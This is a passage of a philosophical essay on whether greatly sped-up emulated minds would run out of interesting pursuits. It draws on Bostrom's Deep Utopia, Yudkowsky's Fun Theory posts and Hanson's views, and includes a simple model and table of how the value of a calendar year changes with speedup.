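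In passages quoted by steve.blog (2024), Bostrom expects each further year of a very long life to bring less that is interesting. He thinks that objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligence. It might stay very high for about a decade, which a kilo-em would experience as 10,000 years. The blog's reviewer thinks this forecast is plainly false, because every new idea combines older ones and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. That is a good reason to think that ideas will never run out, but a weaker reason to think that later ideas will be as important as earlier ones, which is what Bostrom doubts.

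Fulfilment may be easier to secure. Bostrom suggests that people can perhaps have enough fulfilment, though they cannot have enough of what is interesting. If so, ten useful projects in a thousand subjective years might be enough to make a kilo-em's life fulfilling, even though they took up only 1% of it. The projects would also meet a condition of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Hammerton says life in Bostrom's utopia would not meet this condition.

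For the rest of the time, Bostrom sees some hope in small pleasures. He imagines someone drinking their 162,330th cup of tea on their 200th birthday, and suggests it might be worth no less than one they drank a century earlier. A kilo-em would reach that age in 73 calendar days.

The number seems to be a joking reference to the table legs in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a passage from which opens Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Complex Novelty*. In it, a character called Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software gives him a new passion at random intervals, and before woodwork he was devoted to mathematics.

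Peer is never bored, but Yudkowsky does not want to live like him. Yudkowsky thinks a good life needs challenges that keep teaching a person something, which making another table leg would not do. His post is part of the series *Fun Theory*, which asks whether people would ever run out of fun. He answers that they would have much more of it if their intelligence grew as they aged, because a mind that stays at one level can eventually learn most of what it is able to learn.

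He argues that there would always be more for a growing mind to discover. One of his examples is the Busy Beaver numbers, each of which is the longest time any program of a given size can run before it stops. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can find all of them, so finding more of them will keep requiring new ideas. A fast mind could work on such problems and would have little to wait for except computing. But extra speed does not make it cleverer. If a person would reach the limit of their understanding after 10,000 years, a kilo-em with the same abilities would reach it after ten.

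In another post, *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that technological progress should end with people staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He would remove tedious work to make room for better challenges. By that standard, a kilo-em loses little from a shorter wait for a laboratory, because waiting involves no challenge. On Bradford's account, waiting also adds nothing to an achievement.

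Hanson doubts that anyone can predict what would satisfy such minds. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, he objects that Bostrom writes for people with values like his own, although many people in earlier societies cared more about honour or having countless descendants. Values have changed that much in a few centuries, so they could change again during a kilo-em's first year, which would feel to it like a thousand years. It might love something that would bore anyone alive today, or tire of things that now seem inexhaustible.

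### What extra speed is worth

These years add to the value of a fast life only if subjective time counts. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the length of an experience matters in itself, the relevant length is the subjective one. They state this principle without arguing for it, but show what is at stake with the example of a four-year prison sentence. A fast mind could serve thousands of subjective years if the sentence is measured in calendar time, or only a couple of calendar days if it is measured in subjective time.

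Mogensen's reason to accept something like this principle is that how well a life goes seems to depend on how it is for the person living it. But *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* points out that it is hard to say what makes a pain feel longer, apart from the sufferer's belief that it lasted longer. This doubt is more serious for a single sensation than for a whole life, because a thousand subjective years would contain a thousand years of thoughts, conversations and memories, whatever the right account of felt duration is.

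If the principle is right, boredom counts by subjective duration as well. Suppose the world hosts m projects a year for a mind, each needing C years of thinking. Let p be the value of a subjective year spent on them, and q the value of a subjective year spent on everything else. Once k is larger than mC, a calendar year is worth

mCp + (k − mC)q.

Only the second term grows with speed. Each further increase of 1 in k adds one more subjective year without outside projects, which adds q to the value of the calendar year. In the example with ten projects a year, mC is 10. If p is 1, the value of a calendar year is as follows.

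| Speedup k | Years on outside projects | Other years | Value if q = 0.5 | Value if q = 0 | Value if q = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 55 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 505 | 10 | −89 |

If the other years are half as good as those spent on projects, speed is worth a great deal. If they are even slightly bad, the best speed is 10, and a kilo-em would be better off not existing. The value of speeding up a mind depends mainly on whether a life of mathematics, games, books and friends is good, which could differ between minds. A kilo-em living among a million others would always have new books and company. If it lived alone among humans, its other years would be much worse, and they would probably get worse still once it had read everything.

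A fast life also has to be weighed against the slower lives the same hardware could support. By Hanson's estimate, the hardware for one kilo-em could run 1,000 ems at human speed, who would together live as many subjective years. They would have to share the ten projects, but they could all enjoy the spring, the news and the latest discoveries at once. Each would get a full year of outside events in every subjective year, whereas the kilo-em would get about nine hours' worth.

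The kilo-em would get a longer life, which matters most when calendar time is short. If the age of ems lasted only two years, as Hanson thinks it might, a kilo-em would have 2,000 subjective years to learn, make friends and finish what it started, compared with two for an em at human speed.
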